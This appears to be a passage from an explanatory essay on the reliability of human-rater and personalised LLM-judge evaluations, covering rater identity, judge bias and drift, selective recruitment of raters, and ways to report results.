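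Real data show the same pattern. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated two systems, one with 30% of its ratings scrambled, and tested whether 5,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference. When the simulation drew new raters for every conversation, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019. When it kept the same raters across conversations, as real studies do, the p-value rose to 0.045. On a set of social media comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 once the simulation accounted for the batches in which people had worked. Researchers can only make this correction if a dataset gives each rater a persistent identifier, which public benchmarks often omit.

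The number of raters needed depends on the task. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems in Indian languages, the ranking usually settled with 100 to 200 raters. With 200 raters, adding more sentences eventually made the scores more precise but did little to stabilise the ranking. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that, among panels of one to four raters, adding the second rater produced the largest gain in reliability.

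More verdicts can't remove a shared bias. They only make a biased estimate look more precise, as Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*. The researchers added terms for answer order, length and favouritism to a Bradley-Terry model and refitted it to MT-Bench, a set of model-judged conversations. About one in ten pairs of chatbots changed places. The correction needs checking, however, because they report that it raised the chatbots from the judge's own company, and removing favouritism should lower them.

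### Judges that change

The developer's choice of examples can change a judge, though the discussion so far has treated each judge as fixed. In the PERSONAJUDGE study, each rater supplied 40 past verdicts per task as possible examples, and a judge saw at most eight of them. There are about 77 million ways to pick eight verdicts from 40, and plenty remain even after the study's balancing rules exclude many of them. A developer could build ten judges for Ines from ten random selections. If only six of them rank X above Y, her ranking of the two is unsettled, however many answers each judge has read.

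A judge can also give different verdicts on the same input. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, the most consistent judge, Qwen3 32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Developers can make a judge repeat its verdicts by turning off random sampling, but this doesn't make it more accurate. When judging whether summaries matched their sources, Qwen3 scored 79.2% without sampling, an average of 79.4% in single runs with sampling, and 80.6% by majority vote over three runs.

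A judge's scores can be repeatable and still be poor. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave an answer the same score all three times in 97% of cases, yet its scores correlated at only 0.28 with the average of nine people, who agreed with each other almost perfectly. This was a small, old judge, and all the answers came from an even weaker model, so the figures may not apply to current systems. But the larger essay study supports the same conclusion. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between runs of the same judge accounted for 8% of the variance in marks, and this is the only part that averaging many runs reduces. Differences in severity accounted for 17%, and disagreements about particular essays for another 14%.

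Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to identify the individual verdicts that deserve distrust, without knowing the right answers. They look for three warning signs in a panel of judges:

- U: the panel's combined preference is close to even.
- C: individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't match what the other judges' verdicts predict.
- S: the verdict is sensitive to changes such as swapping the order of the answers or rewording the rubric.

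They convert each sign to a percentile between 0 and 1 and combine them:

risk = 1 − ((1 − U) × (1 − C) × (1 − S))^(1/3)

An item at the 90th percentile on one sign and at the median on the other two has a risk of 0.71. On Chatbot Arena data, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human vote on 34% of all items and on about 20% of the half with the lowest risk. The method helps, but a panel can still be confidently wrong, perhaps because its members were trained on similar data.

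It would need changes for personalised judges. If the panel disagrees with one human voter, the reason may be that voter's taste rather than a panel error. The second sign would also give a false alarm whenever Ines's judge correctly differed from everyone else's. The third sign would still be useful.

Model updates cause larger shifts. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed significantly in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A school that changed judges between two years could therefore report a decline in writing standards that never happened. On average, correcting each version with 100 anchor essays removed almost all of the false decline. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so keeping the old version isn't always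 possible.

Rescoring 20 anchor essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays. For a personalised judge, the developer should also compare the new version's anchor scores with the rater's own, because an update may change how the model interprets her examples as well as how strictly it marks.

The rater's standard can change too. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) called this "criteria drift". In its study, nine practitioners used a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks, and they graded GPT-3.5 Turbo's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. Two began by requiring every name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this of only most names. Others added criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and one gave some bad grades just to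 be consistent with earlier ones.

A new criterion can be legitimate, since the practitioners often couldn't know what they cared about until they saw it go wrong. But adding one makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If Farah grades model X's answers in March and model Y's in June, part of the difference may come from what she learned in between. Mixing the two models' answers in every session avoids this, and she can regrade some old answers once her criteria have settled.

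### Choosing favourable raters

A developer who knows people's tastes can improve a model's score without changing the model, by choosing who rates it. In the cycle above, no model has a majority over both of the others, and the developer can pick the winner by recruiting one more person. If that person agrees with Ines, X beats Y by three votes to one and ties with Z, so X is the only unbeaten model. Recruiting someone who agrees with Tom would do the same for Y, and someone who agrees with Farah would do the same for Z.

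The same trick works with averages. Suppose two models, X and Y, are equally popular overall, but individual preferences between them vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If a developer recruits 50 people and reports only the five who prefer X most strongly, X will lead by about 0.85 points. Those five people's scores will also be similar, so their standard error will be below 0.1 and the false lead will look very precise.

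Selection can also be subtler. A company may recruit raters from its own customers, who already like its style. It may drop people as "unreliable" after seeing their scores, or try several sets of examples for each judge and keep the set that most favours its own model. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as removing people who click at random. The best protection is to fix the panel and the exclusion rules before anyone scores the models, and to publish the results with and without the excluded raters. An outside organisation could also choose the panel.

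### Three ways to report the results

Suppose 50 personalised judges score X and Y. Twenty score X 1.4 points higher, and thirty score Y 0.6 points higher. The developer could report a pooled score, the distribution of scores across the judges, or a separate ranking for each person.

X leads by 0.2 points in the pooled score, but the standard error is about 0.14, so the lead is uncertain. A reader who sees only the averages can't tell that 60% of the panel would be better off with Y. The distribution shows this split, and also that X's supporters feel more strongly, provided that a point means roughly the same to everyone. Farah can see from the personal rankings which model her judge ranks higher, but these rankings need far more evidence for each person, as the attempt to rank models for individual Arena voters showed.

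| Report | What a reader can conclude | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled score | Which model this panel rates higher on average, if the gap is clearly larger than the error | How the developer recruited and weighted the raters, how scores were put on one scale, and a standard error that counts people as well as verdicts |
| Distribution across a fixed panel | How many panel members prefer each model, by how much, and whether a new model changes that | The same, plus each judge's agreement with its own rater, any changes to the panel, and how many people each judge represents |
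| Separate personal rankings | Which model probably suits a particular person for the kinds of task tested | That person's held-out agreement and number of verdicts, the uncertainty in the ranking, and how often it changes with new examples or repeated runs |

All three reports should also state the judge model's version and instructions, the scoring date and the anchor items. Accuracy and safety still need separate scores based on a shared standard.

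A panel's results generalise to the public only if the panel is a representative sample of the public. Fifty software engineers may give a very precise measure of what software engineers like, but that may not match what the public likes.

The distribution across a fixed panel is the most useful of the three for tracking progress over time, because the same judges score every model. But raters' tastes change, and developers may learn to please those 50 people. The organisers could replace ten judges each year and have the outgoing and incoming judges score the same models, so readers can see how much of any change in the results comes from the new panel.
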